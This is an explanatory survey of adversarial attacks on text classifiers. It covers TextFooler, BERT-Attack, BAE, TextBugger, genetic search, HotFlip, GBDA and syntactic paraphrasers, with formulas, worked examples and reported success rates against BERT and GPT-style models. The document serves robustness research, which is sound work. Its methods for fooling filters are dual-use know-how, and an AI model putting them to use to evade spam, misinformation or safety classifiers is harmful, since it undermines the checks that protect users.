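# Adversarial text from trained generators: GAN and reinforcement-learning methods compared with word edits and gradient attacks

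## What counts as an adversarial text

An adversarial text is an input that someone has changed so that a language system gets it wrong, even though a human reader would say the correct answer is still the same. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives an example using a version of BERT, a language model from Google, adapted to sort movie reviews into positive and negative. The classifier correctly labelled "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" negative. When "film" was changed to "films", it labelled the sentence positive, although a human reader would still take the review as negative.

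Researchers build such texts mostly to measure robustness, meaning how well a classifier or translation system handles inputs that differ a little from ones it gets right. The practice is older than modern neural networks. Spammers reworded their emails to get past early filters, and *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* (Lei, Wu and colleagues, 2018) traces the contest between spammers and filters back to 2004. The name "adversarial example" came about a decade later, from work on image classifiers.

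Most attacks on text are edit-based. A search procedure replaces, inserts or deletes words or characters in the original until the system makes a mistake, and the search starts again for every input. A smaller line of work trains a generator, a model that writes the whole adversarial sentence itself. In *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*, Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues (2024) explain that a trained generator takes milliseconds, while a search can take minutes or even hours, and that it can restructure a sentence in ways that word swaps cannot. They also explain that the training is unstable and that the sentences may be ungrammatical, repetitive or irrelevant.

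### The formal problem

Write $f$ for the target model, meaning the system under attack (many papers call it the victim). Let $x$ be an input and $y$ its correct label. The attack starts from an input that the target handles correctly, so $f(x) = y$, and looks for a text $x'$ such that

$$f(x') \neq y, \qquad C_1(x,x') = \dots = C_n(x,x') = 1, \qquad h(x') = y.$$

Each $C_i$ is a constraint, an automatic test that returns 1 if the rewrite passes and 0 if it fails. The function $h$ gives the label that human readers would assign, so the last condition is label preservation.

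Published formulas usually omit $h$. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the widely used edit-based attack TextFooler, gives a formula that requires only a changed prediction and a minimum similarity between $x$ and $x'$. The paper states in prose that human readers should still give the old label. The formula in *OASIS* (Chen, Xiao and Liang, 2026) adds a cap on the share of changed words and a limit on the number of queries (inputs sent to the target to read its answer), but it also omits human judgement.

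An attack is untargeted if any wrong label will do, and targeted if the attacker wants a particular one. Translation systems output sentences rather than labels, so attackers replace $f(x') \neq y$ with another goal. Morris and colleagues mention two such goals, which are changing every word of the translation and making a chosen keyword appear in it.

A program can check the constraints, at least roughly. Morris and colleagues sort them into four groups and illustrate each with Shakespeare's "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" A semantic constraint should reject "a winter's day", and a grammatical one should reject "Shall I compares thee". Overlap constraints limit the number of changed characters. The fourth group requires that the text not look tampered with, which rules out "Am I gonna compare thee" even though its grammar and meaning are intact. In practice, each test becomes a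 score with a threshold. Roth and colleagues reject a rewrite if its similarity to the original is below 0.8, or if a language model estimates the probability that it is an acceptable sentence at below 0.5. They also reject it if another model estimates the probability that it contradicts the original at 0.2 or more.

That contradiction test is a proxy for label preservation. Roth and colleagues explain that a proxy is needed because the true label of a newly written sentence is unknown. A program that computed $h$ reliably would be a perfect classifier, which would make the target model unnecessary. An edit can also preserve a sentence's meaning but change its correct label. Morris and colleagues imagine a classifier that separates Modern from Early Modern English, for which changing "why" to "wherefore" would do this.

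Human readers are needed to check whether an altered text keeps its original label, and they do not always find that it does. In *LBA* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), volunteers read movie reviews altered by five edit-based attacks and gave the correct label only 63 to 70 percent of the time, depending on the attack. *LBA* also uses GPT-4o as a judge, which is cheaper than recruiting people but unreliable, since the study's attacks succeeded against a mini version of GPT-4o on about 72 percent of movie reviews, with at most 50 queries each.

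### How a network reads and writes sentences

A neural network computes with numbers, so every word has to become a vector. The simplest is a one-hot vector, which is as long as the vocabulary and has a 1 at the word's position and zeros everywhere else. Most networks then use a table to look up a shorter vector for the word, typically a few hundred numbers, called its embedding. Words that occur in similar contexts end up with similar embeddings. This helps an attacker find synonyms, but antonyms such as "good" and "bad" also occur in similar contexts, so TextFooler and several other attacks use special embeddings that push antonyms apart. A sentence encoder produces one vector for a whole sentence. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word given the words so far, so it can both score a text and write one. In an encoder-decoder model, one network (the encoder) turns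 an input sentence into vectors, and another (the decoder) writes an output sentence from them, word by word. Neural translation systems commonly have this form, as do many paraphrasers, whose output is in the same language as the input.

### Why text is harder than images

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed how cheap an attack on an image can be. Their method takes a single step:

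$$x' = x + \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

Here $J$ is the loss, the error that training reduces, and $\theta$ is the network's weights. The attacker uses the gradient $\nabla_x J$ to find whether brightening or darkening each pixel would raise the loss, and moves every pixel by the same small amount $\epsilon$ in that direction. In the best-known example, $\epsilon$ is 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can store, and the change is invisible. The attack works because these small changes add up. In a linear unit with $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, the total shift is $\epsilon m n$, which grows with the number of pixels while the change to each pixel stays fixed.

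Words do not allow steps of this kind. *Fall of Giants* makes the point with an absurd sum, "dog" + 1 (*Fall of Giants* (2021) concerns attacks on commercial text-analysis services). The target does have a gradient with respect to its embeddings, since those are ordinary numbers. But a small step away from the embedding of "film" leads to a point that, as *Elephant in the Room* (2020) observes, need not belong to any word. Round a short enough step to the nearest word and the result is "film" again. A longer step may reach a different word, but by then the gradient is a poor guide. Lei and colleagues write out the approximation on which such attacks rely:

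$$C(v') \approx C(v) + \langle \nabla C(v),\, v' - v \rangle,$$

where $v$ and $v'$ are the embeddings of the original and the rewritten text and $C$ is the target's score for the wrong label that the attacker wants. For a smooth $C$ the error grows with the square of the distance between $v$ and $v'$, and even synonyms can lie far apart.

Without a reliable gradient to follow, the attacker has to search through combinations of words. TextFooler considers up to 50 synonyms for a word. If every word of a 20-word review had that many, there would be $51^{20}$ versions of the review, more than $10^{34}$. Lei and colleagues proved that finding the best version under a limit on the number of changes is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm does it quickly in every case. Practical attacks search only some of the combinations or make the choice of words continuous. *Gradient-based Adversarial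 Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021) makes the choice continuous with the Gumbel-softmax, which replaces a sampled word with a near one-hot mixture of words.

Another difficulty is that any change to a text can be seen. A hurried reader may miss a changed letter, but a spelling checker may still correct it before the text reaches the target, as Zhang, Sheng and colleagues (2019) point out in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing*.

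The size of an edit is also a poor guide to its effect on meaning. Inserting "not" can negate a sentence, and deleting one letter turns "I hate you" into "I ate you", yet a good paraphrase can replace nearly every word without changing the correct label. Image attacks can limit change with a single number, $\epsilon$, but no single number is enough for text, so text attacks use lists of constraints that differ from paper to paper.

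### What the attacker sees, and what changes

With white-box access, the attacker has the target's weights and can compute gradients. With score-based access, the attacker submits a text and receives the target's confidence in each label. These scores are enough to find the words that most affect the prediction. TextFooler does this by deleting each word in turn and recording how far the confidence in the correct label falls. With label-only access, the attacker receives only the predicted label, so a query that lowers the target's confidence without changing the label looks the same as one that has no effect.

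Names for these settings vary. *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* (2025) divides black-box attacks into soft-label (score-based) and hard-label (label-only) ones. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) uses "grey-box" for score-based access. Researchers disagree somewhat about which setting is realistic. In the *LBA* study, Guo and colleagues argue that most real-world interfaces return no confidence scores. Roth and colleagues point out that most pretrained models on Hugging Face, a public model library, do report them. But anyone who can download such a model can also compute its gradients, so these models are better evidence that white-box attacks are realistic than that score-based ones are.

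Attacks also differ in the unit they change. *RL-ATTACK* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a character-level example from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a second sentence follows from a first. The first sentence was "In this network, Bin Ladin's agenda stood out." The second was "Bin Ladin's agenda stood out among those people." A BERT classifier correctly answered that the second follows from the first, with 92 percent confidence. Replacing the final period with the letter g, making the last word "peopleg", changed the answer to "neutral" with 58 percent confidence. Word-level attacks swap, insert or delete whole words, as in the change from "film" to "films".

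Sentence-level attacks rewrite the whole sentence. One method is back-translation, which translates the sentence into another language and back, and which *destroR* (2025) uses alongside paraphrase. Trained generators usually work at this level as well. Roth and colleagues trained one that rewrote a line of financial news, "Elsewhere, the tendency is towards more developed packaging than before", as "Elsewhere the trend is toward more developed packaging than before". The target classifier's label changed from neutral to positive. In another successful attack, the original reported that net sales "decreased to" EUR 49.8 million from EUR 59.9 million. The generator changed "decreased to" to "limited to", and the label changed from negative to neutral. The figures still show a fall, but the wording is softer, and a reader could reasonably agree with the new label.

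Semantic tests matter more when an attack rewrites whole sentences. A limit on edits makes sense for an attack that alters three letters, but it would reject a paraphraser's good rewrites along with the bad ones. Morris and colleagues therefore exempt paraphrase attacks from this limit.

### The measures

Embedding similarity is the usual automatic test of meaning. A sentence encoder turns the original and the rewrite into vectors $p$ and $q$, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them:

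$$\cos(p,q) = \frac{\sum_i p_i q_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i p_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i q_i^2}}.$$

A score of 1 means that the vectors point in the same direction. The most common encoder in this literature is the Universal Sentence Encoder (USE), whose scores correlated at 0.782 with human ratings on a standard sentence-similarity benchmark. A version of BERT tuned for the task reached 0.865. Encoders spread their scores differently, so a threshold of 0.8 is not equally strict under all of them.

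Perplexity is the usual measure of fluency. A language model reads the text $x_1 \dots x_n$ and gives each word a probability in view of the words before it, and perplexity is

$$\exp\Big(-\tfrac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i \mid x_1 \dots x_{i-1})\Big).$$

If a language model gave every word in a text a probability of 1/50, the text's perplexity would be 50. Lower values mean more predictable text. In the *LBA* study, label-only attacks on BERT rewrote movie reviews with a budget of 100 queries. The rewritten reviews had average perplexities from 207 to 371 under GPT-2, depending on the attack. Perplexity doesn't measure whether the meaning survived, so a fluent sentence with the opposite meaning can have very low perplexity.

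The remaining measures are counts, and a made-up test shows how they fit together. Suppose that a classifier labels 180 of 200 reviews correctly, an accuracy of 90 percent. An attack tries all 180 and, for 135 of them, finds a rewrite that flips the label and passes every constraint. The attack success rate is 135/180, or 75 percent. The 20 reviews that the classifier got wrong from the start do not enter into it. Post-attack accuracy is the share of all 200 reviews that the classifier still gets right, 45/200 or 22.5 percent, and a lower figure means a stronger attack. The two are linked:

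$$\text{post-attack accuracy} = \text{original accuracy} \times (1 - \text{success rate}).$$

Attack success rate can be calculated from a model's accuracy before and after the attack, so papers that report only success rate can be compared with papers that report only accuracy. TextFooler lowered BERT's accuracy on movie reviews from 86.0 to 11.5 percent, a success rate of about 87 percent.

Both figures depend on the constraints. Suppose the attack also flipped 18 more reviews, with rewrites that fell just short of the similarity threshold. Loosening the threshold would raise the success rate to 153/180, or 85 percent, without improving the attack. If readers instead decide that 27 of the original 135 rewrites changed the correct label, only 108 count as adversarial examples, and the rate falls to 60 percent. The success rate also depends on the number of tries. Roth and colleagues let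 their generator write 48 candidates for each input and count a success if any one of them works.

Suppose that the 135 successes took 80 queries each and the 45 failures ran to a limit of 200. The average is 110 over all attempts but 80 over successes alone, so it matters which one a paper reports. For comparison, TextFooler's attack on BERT used 166 queries per movie review. A generator that learns from the target's outputs also queries it during training, and the usual figure omits those queries. For *RL-ATTACK*, Chen and colleagues count only the queries made while attacking, on the grounds that they train against inexpensive offline models. If training in the made-up test had taken 36,000 queries, that would add 200 queries per attack when spread over the 180 attacks, for a total of 310 each, but only 2 per attack when spread over 18,000.

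## Attacks that edit words or follow gradients

Edit-based attacks share most of their components. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *TextAttack*, rebuilt 16 published attacks in one library from four kinds of component. A goal function checks whether the attack has succeeded, for instance by changing the label. A transformation proposes edits to the text, such as swapping a word for a synonym. Constraints reject proposals that stray too far from the original. A search method selects which of the remaining proposals to send to the target and which to keep.

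The parts are interchangeable. TextFooler attacks classifiers, but the same code can attack a translation system if it is given a goal function for translation. The survey *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (2021) sorts attacks by the same scheme. It covers only attacks that modify tokens (words or pieces of words), because these are the most common kind. The scheme also helps show whether a new attack beats an old one because of a better search or looser constraints.

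### TextFooler step by step

Jin and colleagues designed TextFooler for score-based access. It first ranks the words of the text $X$ by how much confidence the target loses without each word $w_i$:

$$I_i = F_Y(X) - F_Y(X_{\setminus w_i}),$$

where $F_Y$ is the target's confidence in the correct label $Y$. If the deletion alone changes the label, TextFooler adds the rise in confidence in the new label, which moves the word up the ranking. It then drops stop words such as "the" and "when", because replacing them tends to break the grammar.

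Next, TextFooler works down the ranking. For each word, it looks up as many as 50 synonyms whose embeddings have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the word's own, and discards any that are a different part of speech. It tries each remaining synonym in the sentence and discards those that push the sentence's similarity score below a threshold. If any surviving candidate changes the target's label, TextFooler returns the one most similar to the original text. Otherwise it keeps the candidate that lowers the target's confidence most and moves on to the next word. The attack fails if it runs out of words.

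Most of the attack's effect comes from the ranking. When Jin and colleagues changed the same share of words but chose them at random, BERT's accuracy after the attack was 68.3 percent on short movie reviews, compared with 11.5 percent with the ranking. On news articles it was 80.8 percent, compared with 12.5 percent.

The sentence similarity test has a smaller effect, and it weakens the attack. Without it, accuracy on the movie reviews fell further, to 6.2 percent, and the average number of queries fell from 166 to 131, but the replacements were worse. In "their computer animated faces are very expressive", TextFooler replaced "expressive" with "affective" when the test was on and with "diction" when it was off. Even with the test, TextFooler changed "shows" to "testify" in "One man shows the ransom money to the other", because "testify" is a synonym of "show" in another sense.

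The paper also describes this test inconsistently. Its prose compares each candidate with the original text, while its pseudocode compares each candidate with the partly edited text. Under the pseudocode's version, a series of small edits could each pass the test but together take the text far from the original.

### A worked example

Suppose a classifier labels "a slow but charming film" positive with confidence 0.90. All the scores in this example are invented. The first query gets that score, and five more get the score with each word deleted:

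| Deleted word | Confidence in "positive" | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| slow | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| but | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| charming | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| film | 0.86 | 0.04 |

With the stop words "a" and "but" removed, the ranking is "charming", "film", "slow". Suppose three synonyms of "charming" pass the filters. Three queries give confidences of 0.88 for "delightful", 0.70 for "cute" and 0.61 for "quaint". None is below 0.5, so the label doesn't change, and the attack keeps "quaint" because it has the lowest confidence. For "film", three more queries give 0.58 for "movie", 0.47 for "picture" and 0.44 for "flick". The last two change the label to negative. Of these, "picture" leaves the sentence closer to the original, so the attack returns "a slow but quaint picture".

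The total is 1 + 5 + 3 + 3 = 12 queries, or 2.4 per word. Jin and colleagues measured between two and eight queries per word, with lower ratios on longer texts. The number of queries depends heavily on the filters. If all 50 synonyms had passed for both words, the attack would have taken 106 queries.

This search is called greedy because it takes the best available step each time and never goes back. After choosing "quaint", it could not test "a slow but delightful flick", which is arguably the better paraphrase. A greedy search still reaches at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63 percent, of the best possible value if each further edit helps less when more edits are already in place, a property called submodularity. Lei and colleagues proved that this property holds for two simplified kinds of network, one of them a recurrent network with a single hidden number per step, but their proof does not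 cover BERT.

### Other sources of replacements

TextFooler looks up synonyms regardless of the surrounding sentence. *BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) gives the example of "The restaurant service was poor", where a synonym list may suggest replacing "poor" with "broke". Two attacks from 2020 use BERT to suggest words that fit the sentence. BERT learned by predicting words masked out of text, so it can rank candidate words for any position.

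*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) ranks words much as TextFooler does, but masks each word instead of deleting it. It then uses BERT to generate replacements from the unmasked sentence. If "cat" were masked in "I like the cat", "dog" would fit equally well, but with the word visible, BERT's suggestions stay closer to the original meaning. Using the unmasked sentence also allows one pass through BERT to produce candidates for every position. For sentiment tasks, the attack uses a dictionary to remove antonyms from the candidates.

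BERT-Attack improved on TextFooler mainly by needing fewer queries. On long IMDB movie reviews, it reduced a BERT classifier's accuracy to 11.4 percent with an average of 454 queries, while TextFooler reduced it to 13.6 percent with 1,134. TextFooler was stronger when both attacks edited the second sentence of inference pairs from the SNLI dataset, leaving the target with 4.0 percent accuracy, compared with 7.4 percent for BERT-Attack.

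BAE masks the word it wants to replace, or inserts a mask beside it and lets BERT fill in an extra word. Masking a word hides it from BERT, which may well fill "the food was ..." with "bad", a problem that BERT-Attack avoids. BAE therefore relies on a sentence similarity threshold of 0.8 and, for replacements, a part-of-speech check. Against BERT, the version that only replaces words was weaker than TextFooler on six of seven datasets, although Garg and Ramakrishnan describe their attacks as almost always stronger. They suggest that words proposed by BERT may have little effect on a classifier built from BERT. The version that both replaces and inserts was stronger than TextFooler on all seven. Insertion lets an attack change the text without removing any words, as in "This lovely film platform offers many pleasant delights and surprises", which the target labelled negative.

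Results for the same baseline attack can vary widely between papers. TextFooler reduced BERT's accuracy on short movie reviews to 30.7 percent in the BAE study and 11.5 percent in its own paper. The rewrites had an average similarity of 0.90 to the source text in the BAE study and 0.65 in the TextFooler paper, so the BAE study probably applied a stricter similarity test.

*TextBugger* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) combines word substitutions with misspellings. For "foolish", the attack can insert a space ("f oolish"), delete a letter ("folish"), swap two letters ("fooilsh"), substitute a lookalike character ("fo0lish") or use a nearby word ("silly"). It keeps whichever edit lowers the target's confidence most. Misspellings work because many classifiers have a fixed dictionary and map everything outside it to a single "unknown" vector, so the classifier can't identify the word but a human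 can still read it. To reduce queries on long texts, the score-based version first submits each sentence on its own, then attacks the sentences that most strongly support the current label.

In 2018 tests of commercial sentiment services, TextBugger succeeded on every IMDB review it tried against Amazon and Microsoft, and on 70.1 percent against Google. It changed less than 9 percent of the words on average for each of the ten systems tested. *ReinforceBug* (2021) ran its own tests of TextBugger and found that it changed more than 59 percent of the words on average. On Twitter data, TextBugger also altered nearly 98 percent of the web addresses, which would no longer work. *ReinforceBug* therefore treats TextBugger's success rate as an overestimate.

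### Searching with a population

A genetic algorithm keeps many partly edited texts instead of committing to one edit at a time. Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, start with 60 copies of the input, each with one word replaced. For each replacement, the algorithm picks a word at random, favouring words with many close synonyms, and finds up to eight neighbours. It uses a language model to keep the four that fit the context best, then chooses among them using the target model's scores.

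The algorithm then makes new texts from pairs of parents, favoring parents for which the target is more confident in the wrong label. Each child takes each of its words at random from one parent or the other, and the algorithm then replaces one more word. The best text of each generation carries over unchanged to the next. The search stops when a text fools the target or after 20 generations.

This attack changed at most 20 percent of the words and succeeded on 97 percent of IMDB reviews against an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a text word by word. Applying the same replacement step greedily, without a population, succeeded on 52 percent. The genetic search needs many queries. Just choosing the replacements can take 240 queries per generation for 60 texts with four candidates each. In the BERT-Attack comparison, the genetic search averaged 6,493 queries on IMDB reviews and left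 BERT with 45.7 percent accuracy, measured on only 50 reviews, which is a much weaker result than TextFooler's.

Population-based search also suits cases where the attacker sees only the label and has no confidence scores for ranking words. *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (2020) first picks 30 percent of the positions at random and replaces the words there with random synonyms, one after another, until the label changes. It then restores original words, starting with those that most improve similarity to the original text, as long as the label stays wrong. Finally, a genetic search improves the result.

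### A gradient step and a dictionary

With white-box access, one backward pass through the network gives the gradient for every word at once, and the attacker can do without most of these queries. The simplest approach applies the sign-of-gradient step from image attacks to a word's embedding, then replaces the word with the nearest real one. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Greedy Attack and Gumbel Attack*, test a version that picks words at random and replaces each word $w$ with

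$$w' = \arg\min_{v} \big\|\,\mathrm{sign}(e(v) - e(w)) - \mathrm{sign}(\nabla J)\,\big\|.$$

Here $e$ is the embedding and $\nabla J$ is the gradient of the loss at $w$. The formula selects a word $v$ whose embedding lies in the right direction from that of $w$ on as many coordinates as possible.

One network in the study used 300-dimensional embeddings, which allow $2^{300}$ (about $10^{90}$) sign patterns, but the attack chose from only 500 common words. If the signs agreed only by chance, the best of these words would match the gradient on about 176 of the 300 coordinates, not far above the 150 expected of a random word. The lookup therefore loses most of the information in the gradient. The formula also ignores the distance to $v$, although the gradient is unreliable over long distances.

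In the TextBugger experiments, a gradient step followed by a nearest-word lookup succeeded on 25.0 to 41.1 percent of texts, depending on the target and dataset. TextBugger's white-box version, which uses gradients only to rank the words, succeeded on 80.2 to 95.2 percent, but the comparison is not quite fair because TextBugger could also misspell words. Changing random words succeeded on less than 3 percent, so the gradient step retains some useful information. Which words are replaced also matters. When Yang and colleagues chose them by gradient size, the same lookup beat their own trained attack on one of the datasets.

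Lei and colleagues also use the gradient to choose which words to replace. They select the words with the largest gradients, then query the target to find the best combination of replacements. This lets them change several words in one round and measure the joint effect of the changes.

### HotFlip

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, avoid the lookup by scoring only swaps that lead to real characters or words. Each token enters the network as a one-hot vector, so swapping token $a$ for token $b$ at position $i$ means lowering one entry from 1 to 0 and raising another from 0 to 1. The estimated change in the loss is

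$$\Delta J \approx \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i^{(a)}} = \big(e(b) - e(a)\big)^{\top} \nabla_{e_i} J.$$

The second form follows from the chain rule when the network looks up embeddings. In an invented example, the two-number embeddings are (1.0, 0.2) for "film", (0.8, 0.4) for "movie" and (1.2, −0.3) for "flick", and the gradient at "film" is (0.5, −1.0). Changing "film" to "movie" would lower the loss by an estimated 0.3, and changing it to "flick" would raise the loss by an estimated 0.6, so HotFlip would choose "flick".

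HotFlip can estimate the effect of every possible swap in a text with one forward and one backward pass. To combine several swaps, it uses a beam search, which keeps the best few partial solutions at each step and recomputes the gradient for each. With a beam of 10 and five swaps, this search takes about 50 forward and 50 backward passes. Testing every swap exactly at each step of the same search would take about 700,000 forward passes for a 200-character text with a 70-character alphabet.

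The estimate works well for characters. HotFlip fooled a character-level news classifier on more than 90 percent of articles, even when success required a confidence of 0.9 in the wrong label. Changing "mood" to "mooP" switched the label of a story about Soweto from world news to science and technology. *White-to-Black* (2019) later used HotFlip's output to train a model that makes such changes itself.

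Swapping words proved much harder. Ebrahimi and colleagues required the old and new words to have an embedding similarity above 0.8 and the same part of speech, and they did not replace stop words. Under these rules, one or two swaps produced only 41 adversarial examples, 2 percent of the movie reviews that the target had classified correctly. The word version of HotFlip was also weak in the TextAttack experiments, where it lowered an LSTM's accuracy on movie reviews from 77.3 to 64.6 percent, while TextFooler lowered it to 2.2 percent. Part of that difference must come from the constraints, because HotFlip also had a limit on the number of changed words and TextFooler did not.

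### GBDA: optimising a table of word probabilities

HotFlip estimates the effect of a whole word swap from a single gradient. GBDA (Gradient-based Distributional Attack; Guo et al., 2021) instead adjusts a table of scores in many small steps. For a text of $n$ tokens and a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, the table $\Theta$ has size $n \times V$, with one row for each position in the text and one score in each row for every token in the vocabulary. A softmax turns each row into probabilities, from which the attacker can sample a text.

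Drawing a token is a jump from one choice to another, so no gradient passes through it. The Gumbel-softmax replaces the draw with a smooth mixture. For position $i$ and token $j$, the weight in the mixture is

$$\tilde\pi_{ij} = \frac{\exp\big((\Theta_{ij} + g_{ij})/T\big)}{\sum_{v} \exp\big((\Theta_{iv} + g_{iv})/T\big)}, \qquad g_{ij} = -\log(-\log u_{ij}),$$

where each $u_{ij}$ is a random number between 0 and 1, and $T$ is a temperature. The noise $g$ has a useful property: the token with the largest sum $\Theta_{ij} + g_{ij}$ is a genuine random draw from the softmax probabilities. A low temperature pushes nearly all the weight onto that token.

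Here is one position with a vocabulary of three words and invented numbers:

| | film | movie | flick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score $\Theta$ | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Softmax probability | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Noise $g$ | −0.5 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| Score plus noise | 1.5 | 2.2 | 0.3 |
| Mixture at $T = 1$ | 0.30 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| Mixture at $T = 0.5$ | 0.19 | 0.79 | 0.02 |
| Mixture at $T = 0.1$ | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

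On this draw the noise favours "movie". The target receives the weighted average of the three embeddings. With the embeddings from the HotFlip example and $T = 0.5$, this average is about (0.85, 0.35), close but not equal to "movie" at (0.8, 0.4). A slight change in any score moves this point slightly, so the gradient of the loss can flow back to $\Theta$. If more weight on "flick" would help fool the target, the next step raises the score of "flick".

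GBDA minimises the average over such draws of three terms:

$$\mathcal{L}(\Theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tilde\pi}\Big[\ell(\tilde\pi, y) + \lambda_{\mathrm{lm}}\,\mathrm{NLL}(\tilde\pi) + \lambda_{\mathrm{sim}}\big(1 - R(x, \tilde\pi)\big)\Big].$$

The first term, $\ell$, is positive until the target scores some wrong label above the correct one by a set margin. It is then zero, so only fluency and similarity matter. The fluency term, NLL, is the text's negative log-likelihood under a language model, which is also the basis of perplexity. The similarity term uses BERTScore, written $R$, which matches each token of the original $x$ with the most similar token of the rewrite. It compares vectors that depend on the surrounding sentence and gives rarer words more weight.

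GBDA starts its table close to the original text by giving each original token a score of 12 or 15 and every other token 0. With a 30,000-token vocabulary, each original token then has a probability of about 84 or 99 percent. GBDA takes 100 optimisation steps with 10 draws each. These draws are mixtures of tokens that only approximate words, so it then draws real texts from the finished table and stops at the first that fools the target.

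With white-box access and up to 100 draws, GBDA reduced BERT's accuracy from 95.1 to 2.5 percent on news articles and from 93.0 to 3.0 percent on IMDB reviews. Guo and colleagues had adapted GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, for classification, and GBDA reduced its accuracy on IMDB reviews from 93.8 to 7.6 percent.

They also tested a transfer attack, in which the attacker optimises the table on GPT-2 and then tries up to 1,000 draws on BERT, seeing only BERT's labels. On news articles, with BERT starting from 95.1 percent, the attacks compared as follows:

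| Attack | Access to BERT | Post-attack accuracy | Queries | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GBDA, transferred from GPT-2 | Labels | 8.8% | 107 | 0.69 |
| BERT-Attack | Scores | 10.6% | 213 | 0.63 |
| TextFooler | Scores | 12.6% | 357 | 0.57 |
| BAE | Scores | 13.0% | 419 | 0.75 |

GBDA had the best accuracy and query results here, and it had the least access. But the query column doesn't count the computation on GPT-2, which took 1,000 draws per input, each with forward and backward passes. The attacker also needs a GPT-2 classifier trained for the same task. Guo and colleagues put the total at about 20 seconds per example, similar to BERT-Attack.

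Edited text with a high similarity score did not always keep the same correct answer. According to the first sentence in one inference example, pesticide concentrations should not exceed official limits where these are available. According to the second, there is "no assigned value" for the maximum concentration in water, and the target correctly classified the pair as a contradiction. GBDA changed "no" to "varying", and the target then classified the second sentence as following from the first, which a reader could easily accept as correct.

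The method can replace tokens but not insert or delete them, so the rewrite keeps the length and most of the structure of the original. The table also needs about 6.5 million scores for a 215-token review with a vocabulary of 30,000, and the attacker discards them before starting on the next review. Yang and colleagues' Gumbel Attack had already avoided this by using the same trick to train a network once to choose the positions and replacements for any input.

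### Updates from 2025

Researchers still use gradient attacks on classifiers of this kind. *Breaking BERT* (2025), for example, uses one to push a BERT classifier of Twitter sentiment towards a chosen wrong label. Large language models present attackers with a different problem because they can output a label that is not on the list. For example, a model given six emotions to choose from, including "joy", may output "happy".

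*Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* deals with this by attacking a substitute for the target model. The attacker sends 50 texts to the target, groups the texts and the returned labels into clusters of similar meaning, and trains a small classifier, the substitute, to predict a text's cluster. The attacker then edits the words that matter most to the substitute, pushing the text towards the cluster farthest from it in meaning, and sends the result to the real target. After the 50 queries used to build the substitute, the attack used one query per text and succeeded on up to 50.81 percent of texts. The targets included ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-4.1, which newer models have since replaced.

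## Paraphrasers and prompted models used without training against the target

The simplest way to attack with whole sentences is to take a model that already paraphrases, have it write many versions of the input, and send them to the target until one gets a wrong answer. The attacker needs only the target's labels. If each rewrite had the same chance $p$ of fooling the target, independently of the others, $k$ rewrites would succeed with probability

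$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

If each rewrite succeeds independently with probability $p = 0.05$, the chance that at least one succeeds is 40 percent with ten rewrites and 92 percent with fifty. In practice, extra tries help less than this because rewrites of one sentence tend to resemble each other. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to make the rewrites more varied.

Keeping only the rewrites that change the target's answer also favours paraphrases that change the meaning. Suppose a paraphraser rewrites 100 positive reviews, of which 90 stay positive and 10 become negative. A classifier that is right 90 percent of the time will wrongly label 9 of the 90 as negative and correctly label 9 of the 10 as negative. The attacker counts 18 successes, but only the 9 that stayed positive are adversarial examples, because the classifier was right about the other 9.

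### Paraphrasing to a template

Iyyer, Wieting and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks*, varied their paraphrases by specifying the sentence structure. Their network, SCPN, takes a sentence and a parse tree, which shows how a sentence divides into nested phrases, and generates a paraphrase with that structure. They trained it on more than 50 million pairs, each consisting of an English sentence and an English translation of its Czech counterpart. They parsed the sentences and trained SCPN to produce one sentence of each pair, given its parse and the other sentence.

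SCPN is an encoder-decoder model with one extra input. At each step $t$, its decoder computes

$$h_t = \mathrm{LSTM}([w_{t-1};\, a_t;\, z_t]),$$

where $w_{t-1}$ is the embedding of the previous word, $a_t$ summarises the relevant parts of the input sentence, and $z_t$ summarises the relevant parts of the target parse. Without $z_t$, the network reused its input's basic structure 38.6 percent of the time.

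Supplying a full parse tree for every rewrite would be tedious, so the attacker gives SCPN only a template, which is the top two levels of the tree. For "She drove home", the template is a sentence made of a noun phrase and a verb phrase. A second network expands the template into a full parse. The paraphrase matched the requested template only 51.6 percent of the time, and some templates do not suit the sentence. Given a question template, for example, SCPN turned "you seem to be an excellent burglar when the time comes" into "can i get a good burglar when the time comes?"

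To attack a classifier, Iyyer and colleagues drew ten templates at random from the 20 most common and filtered out rewrites that differed too much from the original. One successful rewrite turned "there is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" into "in watching the child suffer, there is no pleasure". On movie-review sentences, at least one rewrite overturned an LSTM's correct prediction for 41.8 percent of examples, compared with 20.2 percent for ten back-translations. These appear to be shares of all held-out sentences. If so, the attack succeeded on about 50 percent of the sentences the LSTM had classified correctly, since it was right on about 83 percent of test sentences.

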